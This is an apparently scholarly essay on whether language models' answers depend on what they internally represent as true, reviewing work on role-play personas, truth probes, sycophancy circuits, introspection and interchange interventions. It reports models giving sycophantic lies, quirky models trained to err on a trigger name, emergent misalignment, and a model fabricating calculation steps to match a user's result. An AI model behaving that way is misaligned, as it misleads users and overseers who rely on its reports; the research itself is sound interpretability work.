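When an AI has no belief that settles a question, the questioner can often ask a clearer one. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that assembles a strawberry from scratch on a plate. Whether the result counts as a real strawberry depends on how people choose to use the word, and the AI may have no belief that settles it. Whether somebody picked it from a strawberry plant is a much clearer question, which the AI can answer from its model of how the object got there.

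## Whose belief counts when a model plays a character?

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with the example of a language model that says the Earth orbits the Sun, then denies it when a user asks it to speak as Aristotle. The denial presumably contradicts what the network represents about the solar system, but it fits what the character believes. A third possible believer is whatever takes part in that one conversation. Under the dependence definition, an answer is honest only if it comes from the system's own belief, so whether the denial is honest depends on what we take the system to be.

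### Candidates for the believer

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing roles, which lets people use everyday words for mental states without attributing to the network human characteristics it lacks. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that simple chatbots don't literally have beliefs, and that the role isn't a single character fixed at the start of a dialogue. On this view, Aristotle's denial and the ordinary assistant's answers are neither honest nor dishonest, because there are no beliefs behind them. But the dependence definition requires only an internal state that guides predictions and choices, and a network could have one even if "belief" is too strong a word for it.

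In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) attribute the beliefs to the characters. A network that learns to predict text has to represent the people in that text. In one of their examples, a model has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know in order to continue a story in which she asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. Developers then refine one such character, or persona, called "the Assistant", by training the network further on dialogues between it and a user. According to the persona selection model, people who talk to Claude are mainly talking to the Assistant. It makes sense to ask what the Assistant believes, even if it is risky to ascribe beliefs to the network.

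Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against the view that a character's mind is only the user's projection. If the character's beliefs are the ones that count, Aristotle's denial is honest. But a network could then make any falsehood honest by switching to a character who believes it.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ascribes quasi-beliefs to the conversation. A system quasi-believes something if people can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. This standard is low enough that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map would meet it, according to a remark by Chalmers that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Chalmers treats the conversation as a thread, a series of runs of a model in which each run inherits the conversation so far. An assistant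 that starts playing Aristotle halfway through is therefore still the same interlocutor. Congdon objects that a single instruction to play a villain would reverse the thread's quasi-beliefs, so they look more like predictions about a context than a state of mind. Inferring them from the thread's assertions would also make the definition of honesty circular again.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman likewise assign beliefs and desires to each conversation. Goldstein suggests in a comment on the pauldfr newsletter that talk of personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs that fits the whole model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that Goldstein and Lederman's agents tend to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursue goals set by the prompt. When a model plays Aristotle, this view suggests that the agent knows the Earth orbits the Sun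 and is playing the part the user gave it.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread. A virtual instance is a single model running on a single conversation, whichever machines do the computing. Within an instance, internal activity from earlier words feeds directly into the processing of later ones, so it can carry a belief that appears nowhere in the text. If another model takes over, it receives only the transcript and must build its own internal states from that. An unstated belief of the old model can then affect the new model's answers only through what the old model wrote. A causal definition of honesty therefore fits the instance better than the thread.

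They also take seriously two views that divide minds by persona, which they define as a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. A mind might be the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, or the machinery in a network that produces that persona in every conversation. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which a model had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and edited the stored activity from its earlier replies without changing the text. Asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. So the persona had an internal basis that affected the answers.

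Aristotle probably isn't a persona in this sense. Beckmann and Butlin treat historical figures as roles, which are a shallow layer on top of a persona. Their main evidence is the experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues.

### What the network represents in character

Sturgeon and colleagues studied 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. The main comparison is between two kinds of statement that are false today. *Era-believed* statements are ones the character would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. *Era-false* statements cover similar topics, but the character would have rejected them. If playing Darwin just made a network worse at recognising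 falsehoods, the network should treat both kinds as truer. If the network took on Darwin's view of the world, it should treat only the era-believed statements as truer. Other categories included truths that the era accepted, truths that it rejected and facts about the modern world.

The researchers created the characters in four ways: describing the character in a prompt, supplying biographical questions and answers, fine-tuning the network on 300 answers in the character's voice, or using a method called Open Character Training. Open Character Training starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the network to prefer answers that fit the description over its own out-of-character answers, and then trains it on accounts of itself that it writes as the character.

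For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case bad medical advice, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects.

They measured changes with truth probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. Fine-tuning can alter how a network represents truth, so they trained a separate probe for each fine-tuned network. They then rescaled the probes' scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. A shift of 0.05 means a statement moved a twentieth of the way from the average false statement to the average true one.

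There were two tests of behaviour. In one, the researchers inserted a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, objected that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether the model defended it. In the other, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim, and recorded whether the model reasoned as though the claim were true. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Falsehoods | Shift in truth reading | Defended | Reasoned from |
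|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the character's answers | Era-believed | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | Era-believed | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models answered questions about their identity in character 98.4% of the time. But false statements that people in the character's era believed scored 0.43 on the truth scale, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true both then and now. When challenged, the models withdrew most of the false claims, often while still talking like the character. They defended 64.9% of the claims that are still true, so politeness alone doesn't explain the withdrawals.

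Open Character Training went deeper. It also made the Llama models deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The 0.28 averages two kinds of falsehood: denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The 56% covers 13 kinds of statement, including simple errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The misaligned model often defended these simple errors too, although their truth readings had hardly moved, so the test partly measured the model's general tendency to stand by what it had said.

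Sturgeon and colleagues describe the 0.124 inconsistently, first as a shift like the others and later as the gap between era-believed and era-false statements at layer 30 of the network. At layer 56, where they took the reading for emergent misalignment, the gap was 0.201 after Open Character Training and close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning. Layer 56 is the better guide, because they found that a probe at layer 30 did no better than chance on statements in chat format. The contrast between ordinary fine-tuning and Open Character Training is fairly secure, but the difference between 0.124 and 0.28 means little.

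The amount of training doesn't seem to explain why emergent misalignment had such a large effect. In a separate comparison on Llama with 7,049 examples each, character training shifted the truth reading by 0.17 and emergent misalignment shifted it by 0.44. The models with character training defended 3.3% of their false claims, compared with 45.8% for the emergently misaligned models.

Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than belief. They use "belief" as shorthand for the probe readings and the two behavioural tests together. But they have good evidence that the truth probe isn't just detecting what the character would say. A second probe, trained to separate era-believed from era-false statements, was 95.2% accurate, but its direction in the network's activity was almost unrelated to the truth probe's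 (a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 means the same direction). The network seems to represent what Darwin would accept separately from what is true.

Sturgeon and colleagues first placed each statement on the user's side of the conversation, then repeated the measurement with the statements on the model's side, and the results hardly changed. The second measurement matters because Beckmann and Butlin found, in another small experiment, that a model's persona was not active while it processed the user's words. A probe applied there might therefore miss a belief that the model holds only while speaking in character.

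The evidence is mixed. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the representation of truth itself varied with the persona. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the two findings are compatible if a role such as Darwin leaves the underlying persona in place, while emergent misalignment replaces it. But they acknowledge that researchers have only partial evidence for distinct personas in a network.

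### Performance and sincere error

Suppose a museum chatbot plays Darwin, and a visitor who wants to know what Darwin thought asks it what carries light. The relevant belief is still the network's, but it is a belief about Darwin rather than about light. That belief supports the answer "the aether", so the answer can be honest, like the creationist teacher's lesson on evolution.

Suppose a developer secretly instructs a medical chatbot to play a Victorian doctor, and a patient asks what causes cholera. If the network represents the answer "bad air" as false but gives it anyway, the network is being dishonest, even if the doctor it plays sincerely believes the answer. The patient asked about cholera and doesn't know that the chatbot is answering a question about Victorian opinion.

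Deep training might instead change what the network represents as true. If the new representation also guided its predictions and choices, "bad air" would be closer to a sincere error, though the patient would still get the same wrong answer. Under the dependence definition, a developer could therefore make a dishonest system honest by training it to believe its own falsehoods. Anyone who reports that training has made a model more honest should also check that its beliefs haven't become less accurate.

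### The Assistant as a character

The question of whose belief counts also arises when nobody has asked the model to play a character, because the Assistant is itself a character the model was trained to play. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) locates the Assistant among other characters in the internal activity of several models. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), to the extent that a model has a self, that self is the Assistant.

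Chalmers has argued that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than playing it. Jack Lindsey, a co-author of *The Persona Selection Model*, asked in reply whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript realizes Kennedy. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, which recounts the exchange, argues that the Assistant is a much more accurate self-model than Kennedy. A model that took itself to be Kennedy would soon find that it couldn't sign a cheque or walk anywhere, whereas one that takes itself to be the Assistant does encounter users and Python interpreters. This is a reason to expect the Assistant's beliefs to stay close to those the network relies on in its work.

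A model's beliefs can still differ from those of the character it plays. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author might believe this too, or might know better and want the character to be wrong. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the network predicted the Assistant would say "no" to such simple questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. If so, the false answer came from a prediction about the character rather than a false belief about the sum.

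Judging honesty only by the active character's beliefs would also fail to rule out the evaluator simulator. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that training gives a network a simple mechanism for selecting personas, such as one that favours whichever persona keeps the user engaged. Suppose the code reviewer has one persona that believes the code has a bug and another that believes it is sound, and the network selects the one the engineer will agree with. Each persona sincerely reports its own belief, but the engineer always hears what he already thinks.

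For questions about the world, the belief that counts should therefore be the one the network relies on in that conversation, and changing the persona should not change the answer if that belief stays the same. If the network has no such belief because its representation of truth varies with the persona, a claim of honesty must be limited to one persona, and the evaluator model must not affect whether that persona answers. For example, a developer might claim that when a model speaks as the Assistant, its answers about bugs come from the same state that guides the code it writes. That claim would not cover a long conversation where the model had drifted into another persona.

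## Do the answers of present models depend on what they represent as true?

To find out, researchers have to change what a model represents as true and see whether its answer changes too. Most use a *direction*, a pattern of internal activity that is stronger for true statements than for false ones. They can add this pattern to the model's activity, or remove it, while the model answers.

### Steering along truth directions

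In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues made a model's answers substantially more truthful by shifting the activity of a few attention heads along directions associated with truth. The same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark changed a model's true-or-false judgments by intervening on its internal activity. These results suggested that a network might have a single representation of truth on which all its answers depend. Other researchers then found that probes trained on one kind of statement often failed on another, and some concluded that models contain several distinct representations of truth.

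In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both camps were partly right. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

These probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying. To test sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model science questions, asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user expected falsehoods and a true statement counted as the lie. On both, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, meaning they had about a 55% chance of ranking a random honest example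 above a random dishonest one, compared with 50% for guessing.

The labels for the "dishonest person" are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0 there, while a probe that tracked what the user expected would score close to 1. The ordinary truth probes did not consistently score close to either value, so a simple instruction was enough to change what their readings meant.

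A probe trained on all the data did well in every domain, which shows that a general truth direction exists even though training on one domain doesn't find it. To look for others, the researchers removed each direction they found from the recorded activity and trained a new probe on what was left. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that worked in a single domain and were close to useless elsewhere. The same network therefore contains truth directions that range from general to highly specific.

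Ying and colleagues then tested which directions the answers use. They added each direction to a middle layer of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and gave the model 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The domain-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07.

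These effects are small. A change of 0.05 in the gap multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e^0.05, or about 1.05, so odds of 4 to 1 become 4.2 to 1. The general direction would lower the same odds to about 3.7 to 1. The specific directions helped most where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and did very little where it favoured the wrong one. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions change the model's confidence but don't reliably flip its answers.

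The weak effect may mean that the model's answers depend only slightly on what it represents as true, or that a single direction captures only a small part of that representation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. But the general direction tracks truth in every domain and still makes factual answers slightly worse, which shows that the representation easiest to use for monitoring needn't be the one that produces the answers. The researchers suggest that this direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and the direction they found for sycophancy made factual answers even worse.

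They also compared chat models with their base models, which had not yet been trained to be assistants. Probes trained on ordinary truths identified sycophantic lies with a score of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. In the chat versions, the score fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. This suggests that after chat training, the model's internal representation of a sycophantic lie is less like that of an ordinary falsehood. The model may have stopped representing such answers as false, or it may represent their falsity in some other way. A probe trained on sycophantic lies identified them almost perfectly, but it could be detecting deference rather than falsehood.

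### Are deceptive answers less stable?

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) disturbed models in ways that didn't target truth. They gave models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to choose immediately, and usually favoured it more strongly when they reasoned first.

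The deceptive choices were also less stable than the honest ones. Whether the researchers reworded the dilemmas, sampled new lines of reasoning or added random noise to the internal activity, deceptive choices flipped to honest ones much more often than the reverse. The researchers infer that deception occupies smaller regions of the space of possible internal states, so a small change is more likely to move the model out of them.

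Some of this asymmetry would appear even if the regions were the same size. If a model chose the honest option at random 80% of the time, then on a second try 80% of its deceptive choices would flip, but only 20% of its honest ones. In a better test, the researchers took the internal states at the end of two lines of reasoning that had led to the same choice, and moved gradually from one state to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the choice stayed the same along all 192 paths between honest states, but along only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. In Qwen 3 4B, it stayed the same along every path of both kinds until the researchers added noise, and then the two kinds differed only slightly.

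The model's written reasoning explained little about its deceptive choices. When another model read only the part of the reasoning before the decision was revealed, it predicted honest choices with 97% accuracy and deceptive ones with 53%, which is close to guessing.

The experiments suggest that these models have a fairly stable tendency to recommend honesty, but they are only indirect evidence about whether a model's own factual statements depend on what it represents as true. The models were recommending what someone should do, and a model that advises you to accept undeserved praise may be sincerely reporting its view.

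### When a probe and an answer disagree

A model that asserts a statement a probe classifies as false is not necessarily lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to check whether such disagreements are lies. It tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are now very old, on three sets of questions and sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model were.

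In most cases where the probe and the model disagreed, at least one of them had low confidence. Cases that looked like lying, where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, were rare except on CREAK, a set of true and false claims. Even there the evidence is weak. GPT-J's answers to CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, which is about chance, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. The researchers thought a better prompt could change the results substantially.

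They also found that the model sometimes had information the probe lacked. Averaging the model's probabilities with the probe's gave better accuracy than the probe alone in four of six cases. When they trained GPT2-XL further on correct answers, its answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points. So we can't assume that the probe reads the model's real belief and that the answer is a degraded copy of it.

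Alex Mallen and colleagues later produced the disagreement on purpose. They took models that could already answer a set of questions and trained them to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. When these "quirky" models gave a wrong answer, probes on their middle layers usually still gave the correct one. This is good evidence that a network can work out the truth and output something else. But because the researchers trained the models to do this, the experiment provides little evidence about how often it happens without such training.

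More recent work questions what these probes measure once a conversation is under way. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to tell whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then froze the probe and kept using it as the user replied. If it measured truth, its score should have risen only when a wrong answer became right. But the score also rose when the user asked again and the model repeated its wrong answer, on 79 of the 80 distinct questions where this happened. It fell when the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. The score seemed to track whether the model was settled on its answer.

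This is a warning more than a general result. Tran made no interventions, and the pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions the probe had not seen in training but not for four other models. Still, when a probe and an answer agree after several turns, the probe may be following the answer, so their agreement doesn't prove that the answer reports a belief.

### What a user's opinion changes

Sycophancy is a more natural test than a trained quirk because the outside influence on the answer is visible in the prompt. Suppose a model correctly answers "helium" to a neutral question, but switches to "hydrogen" when the user adds "I believe the answer is hydrogen". At least three explanations could account for what happened inside the model, and they differ in what they predict and in whether the answer was honest.

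| What the opinion did | Answer if the user won't see it | Later judgment of "hydrogen" | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model still represents helium as correct, but wants to please this user | Helium | False | No |
| The model now represents hydrogen as correct | Hydrogen | True | Yes, but mistaken |
| The opinion diverted the answer without changing what the model represents as true | Hydrogen | False | No |

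Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the point at which a user's opinion takes effect. They gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion, and the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. The models couldn't have answered some of these questions anyway, so not all of these choices went against what they knew. The researchers then used the logit lens, which shows what answer the network would give if it stopped at a particular layer.

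Llama 3.1 8B began to favour the correct answer around layers 16 to 19 when nobody had stated an opinion, but it never developed a strong preference for that answer when the user had stated one. Despite the paper's title, the model doesn't seem to settle on the truth and then have it overridden. However, the logit lens only detects activity that is already in the form of an answer, so it could miss a belief that the network represents in some other form.

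Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, avoided this problem by intervening on the model's activity. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly without the user's opinion and incorrectly with it. They ran the model with the opinion and, one layer at a time, replaced its activity at the last word of the prompt with activity from a run without the opinion. For comparison, they made prompts with no opinion and swapped the letters of two options to change the correct letter.

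In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the activity in the swapped-letter prompts had an effect only from layer 17 on, where the model retrieves its answer. In the prompts with an opinion, the replacement began to restore the correct answer earlier, around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore affected the model's processing before it retrieved an answer, and biased what it retrieved.

A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carries the opinion. When Chen and colleagues silenced these heads, most of the sycophancy disappeared and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. The heads did more than copy a letter or a word from the prompt, since eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. This is about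 as close as anyone has come to finding an evaluator model in a real network and showing that it changes the answer.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced the process through to the answer, using persuasive passages instead of a bare opinion. In four families of models, they found a few attention heads in the middle layers that copy an option towards the output without reasoning about the question. Persuasion works mainly by changing which option these heads attend to. In Llama 3, restoring only the most important head's attention to its state before persuasion raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points, and restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47.

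The persuaded models still had information about which option was correct. Sun and colleagues could distinguish that option from the one the passage promoted, using activity that feeds into those heads. They then trained a tiny correction to the heads' attention. On new questions, it raised accuracy under persuasion by between 12 and 41 points, depending on the model, and left unchanged about 95% of the decisions that the models had made correctly without persuasion. The correction may work by lowering the score of whatever option the passage promotes, so it needn't use information about truth directly. But the models would then choose the correct answer only if they still favoured it over the remaining options.

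### Does the model notice the error?

These studies suggest that the user's opinion affects the model's answer directly, rather than by changing what the model represents as true. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the stronger claim that the model detects the user's mistake and agrees with it anyway.

Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve models, first by how differently they behaved when a user's claim was wrong and when it was right, then by how differently they behaved on false and true statements with no user involved. The top heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%, where chance would give about one shared head per model. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

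Some of the best evidence that a model's answers causally depend on what it represents as true comes from a small Gemma model. When the model resisted a mistaken user, it did so because of a signal that also distinguishes true statements from false ones. Without that signal, it usually gave in.

It is weaker evidence for the claim in the title. The comparison of heads averages over many prompts, including those where the model did not go on to agree. Gemma agreed in only 28% of cases, so the average signal could come mostly from the cases where it disagreed. To show that a model knows it is wrong and agrees anyway, we would want to see the signal in the cases where it agreed.

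Silencing the heads also didn't affect how well the model judged isolated statements, which is strange, because accuracy should have collapsed if those heads carried its only representation of truth. The model presumably has other ways of judging a plain statement and uses these heads mainly when a user is pressuring it. Pandey repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% before and after, but that is chance on true-or-false questions, so the result can't show whether silencing the heads harms accuracy.

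Pandey's results seem to contradict those of Ying and colleagues. In three of Pandey's models, probes trained on sycophancy also detected factual falsehoods, with scores of 0.83 to 0.85, whereas Ying and colleagues found almost no transfer between the two. The results probably differ because the probes measured different things. Pandey recorded activity at the end of the prompt, before the model answered, and compared users who were wrong with users who were right. Ying and colleagues recorded activity while the model wrote its answer, and compared answers it had switched with answers it had kept. A model might therefore register that the user's claim is false while reading it, yet not represent its own agreement as false while writing it.

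Later training can change the behaviour without changing the error signal. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta made by retraining the same base model. In both models, sycophancy and factual judgment share almost the same proportion of heads (57 of 72 in the older model and 51 of 72 in the newer one). When Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from the models' activity, agreement rose by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. The newer model's resistance to users therefore seems to depend more on the error signal.

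### Is sycophancy an honest mistake?

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer a rival account of sycophancy, in which the model treats the user's opinion as evidence and gives it too much weight. A reasonable person should sometimes change their mind after hearing a confident claim, but a model that does this too readily is gullible. If the model's belief really changes and its answer changes as a result, the dependence definition counts the answer as honest.

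They tested two recent models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions the models had answered correctly, attributing the same wrong claim to different sources. The models followed an expert or a textbook much more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's. Models should weigh evidence this way, and it is a clear change from the small models Wang and colleagues had studied, which followed a self-described beginner about as often as a professor.

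The researchers then told the models either that the user would read the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would read it. The user's wrong opinion shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. They checked separately that the models understood the instruction and used it when it mattered.

This counts against the idea that a model says "hydrogen" to please the listener. It doesn't rule out a trained habit of agreeing no matter who is listening. The models also knew in both cases that their score depended only on factual correctness, which may have weakened any motive to please the user.

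Shapira and colleagues searched two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for weights that supported sycophancy and set 1,000 of them to zero, about one in every ten million weights. Sycophancy dropped, even on new questions and new kinds of pressure, but the models also accepted correct information from reliable sources less often. Their other abilities barely changed. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. By comparison, two searches using different samples of sycophancy share 70% to 85% of their weights, so the two behaviours depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

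The link between resisting suggestions and resisting corrections also appears in comparisons of whole models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a credible source offered a correction that the model should have accepted, Opus 5 accepted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Some of what looks like honesty under pressure may therefore just be a general tendency to keep the same answer.

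None of this shows that the model's belief changes along with its answer. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish what a model thinks beyond what it says. An expert's opinion could have a stronger effect than other opinions even if it only diverted the model's retrieval of an answer, without changing its belief.

After each of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, Tran measured the probability the model gave to that answer being true. When a user talked the model out of a correct answer and into a wrong one, this probability fell by 0.85 on average. The model had adopted the user's answer but, when asked to judge it, rated it as almost certainly false. We wouldn't expect this of a model that had been sincerely persuaded.

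The combined evidence best fits the last row of the table. The user's opinion still changes the model's answer when the user can't see that answer, which suggests that the model isn't tailoring its reply to please a listener. The opinion doesn't fully change the model's own assessment, which suggests that the model hasn't simply been convinced. The interventions by Chen, Sun and their colleagues show one way an opinion could change the answer without fully changing the assessment. But these findings come from different models. Researchers ran the test with the private grader on large commercial models, examined the internals of only much smaller ones, and measured self-assessment in a single model with seven billion parameters. A user's opinion could well persuade a large model even if it changes a small model's answer without fully persuading it.

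The mechanism also depends on the form of the pressure. Chen and colleagues found that when the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer and apparently suppressed it. This does not establish that a belief was overruled, because the model's first answer was already in the conversation and the heads may have been suppressing a word in that text. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that factual sycophancy shares its mechanism with excessive praise or with agreement on moral questions, so none of these results should be extended to flattery.

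Sometimes the model has no belief about the answer and relies on the user's suggestion instead. Anthropic's 2025 tracing study, the source of the Dallas and Austin example, includes a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't compute. The user had mentioned the result they got, and the model worked backwards from it, chose a value for the cosine that would lead to it, and presented the steps as a calculation. The honest answer was that it couldn't compute the cosine. A reader would have taken the steps as independent confirmation of the user's result.

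### Reports on planted states

In the experiments described so far, researchers had to guess which internal state was the belief. They can avoid this by planting a state and asking the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey injected concepts, such as that of text in capital letters, into a Claude model's activations, told the model that he might be doing so, and asked whether it noticed anything.

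Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected an injected concept. When the concept was capital letters, it reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It did so before the injection had affected its own text in any way that could have revealed the concept, so the report must have come from the internal state. But even with the injection at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time, and the other models did worse.

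In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked the model about it. The model normally said that the word was an accident. But if he had also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, it said that it had intended the word. This was an honest mistake, because the answer depended on the model's internal record of what it had been about to say, and Lindsey had made that record false.

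Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model can detect a planted state and still deny it. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model almost always denied any injection, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last few layers. After the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

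This improvement is remarkable, but it also shows that the model's answers clearly fail the dependence condition. Under the definition, the content of an answer should change only if the state it reports changes. The planted state was the same with and without the document, yet the model's answer about it often differed.

It is also unclear how much of the planted content reaches the model's reports. With nine concepts to choose from, a perfect report would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits of information. The Qwen model's reports carried 0.61 bits without the extra prompting and 1.05 bits with it, at most about a third of the total. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic (2026)* is more sceptical and argues that models' introspection does not depend on content. For this reason *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness (2026)* scores a model separately for noticing an injection and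 for naming the right concept. If a model notices something odd and guesses what it is, its answer depends on the presence of the state but not on its content, and honesty requires both.

### Which questions the evidence covers

The evidence that a model's answers depend on what it represents as true is strongest for short factual questions asked without pressure. Replacing the internal representation of Texas with that of California in a Claude model changed the capital it named. Steering along domain-specific truth directions also moves answers the right way, but only slightly. The replacement is the stronger result, and it involved the particular fact the answer was about. A general representation of truth seems to influence a model's answers much less than the specific content it has retrieved.

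A model's answers depend much less reliably on what it represents as true once a user has stated an opinion. In open models of up to about nine billion parameters, researchers have found the parts that carry the opinion, removed them and recovered the correct answer, so something other than the model's knowledge had determined what it said. The evidence for the largest commercial models is only behavioural, and it shows that their answers still shift with a user's unsupported claims. In a few models, under favourable prompting, reports about the model's own internal states sometimes depend on those states.

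Almost all of these experiments use questions with known answers, because the researchers need to know the right answer to tell whether the model abandoned it. Most of the questions are multiple-choice or answerable in a few words. So there is hardly any evidence about long answers, or about questions whose answers nobody can check, which are the ones for which people most need an honest AI. Nobody has run the full test the definition requires, which is to set a model's belief and its evaluator model independently and see which one the answer depends on.

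## Can anyone verify that an answer came from belief?

It is fairly clear how a test of the dependence definition would work, at least in theory. Suppose a team has full access to the network of the AI that reviews code and wants to know whether the AI's bug reports come from its beliefs.

### Swapping one state at a time

1. The team looks for a candidate belief state. It should be internal activity that shifts the reviewer's choices, such as whether it calls a function in its own programs. They leave its reports out of the search.
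2. They look for a candidate evaluator model, which should change when the prompt describes a more or less experienced engineer and the code stays the same.
3. They pick two programs. On the first, the reviewer believes there is a bug and expects the engineer to think so too. On the second, it believes the code is sound and expects the engineer to agree.
4. They run the first program again with the belief state copied in from the second. Wherever the evaluator model would react to the new belief, they write its original value back in.
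5. They run the first program once more, this time copying in the evaluator model and keeping the original belief.
6. They compare the answers with those the definition predicts, and repeat with other pairs of programs.

A single pair is enough to separate four of the reviewers described earlier, all of which report a bug in the first program when nobody interferes:

| Reviewer | No swap | Belief swapped | Evaluator model swapped |
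|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Bug | Sound | Bug |
| Simulator | Bug | Bug | Sound |
| Cautious (both) | Bug | Sound | Sound |
| Eager (either) | Bug | Bug | Bug |

Only the translator gives the answers in the first row. To rule out flukes, the team also needs pairs of programs with bugs on different lines, since the reported line should change with the belief. After each belief swap, they should check that the reviewer's choices have also changed. If only the report changes, they have probably altered part of the mechanism that produces reports rather than a belief.

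### Causal abstraction

Researchers call a swap of this kind an interchange intervention. Atticus Geiger and colleagues built a general theory around it in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). A researcher compares a network with a much simpler causal model, or algorithm, such as "form a belief about the code, then report it". The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activity, then makes the same swap in both. If the network and the algorithm give matching outputs after every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a correct description that leaves out detail.

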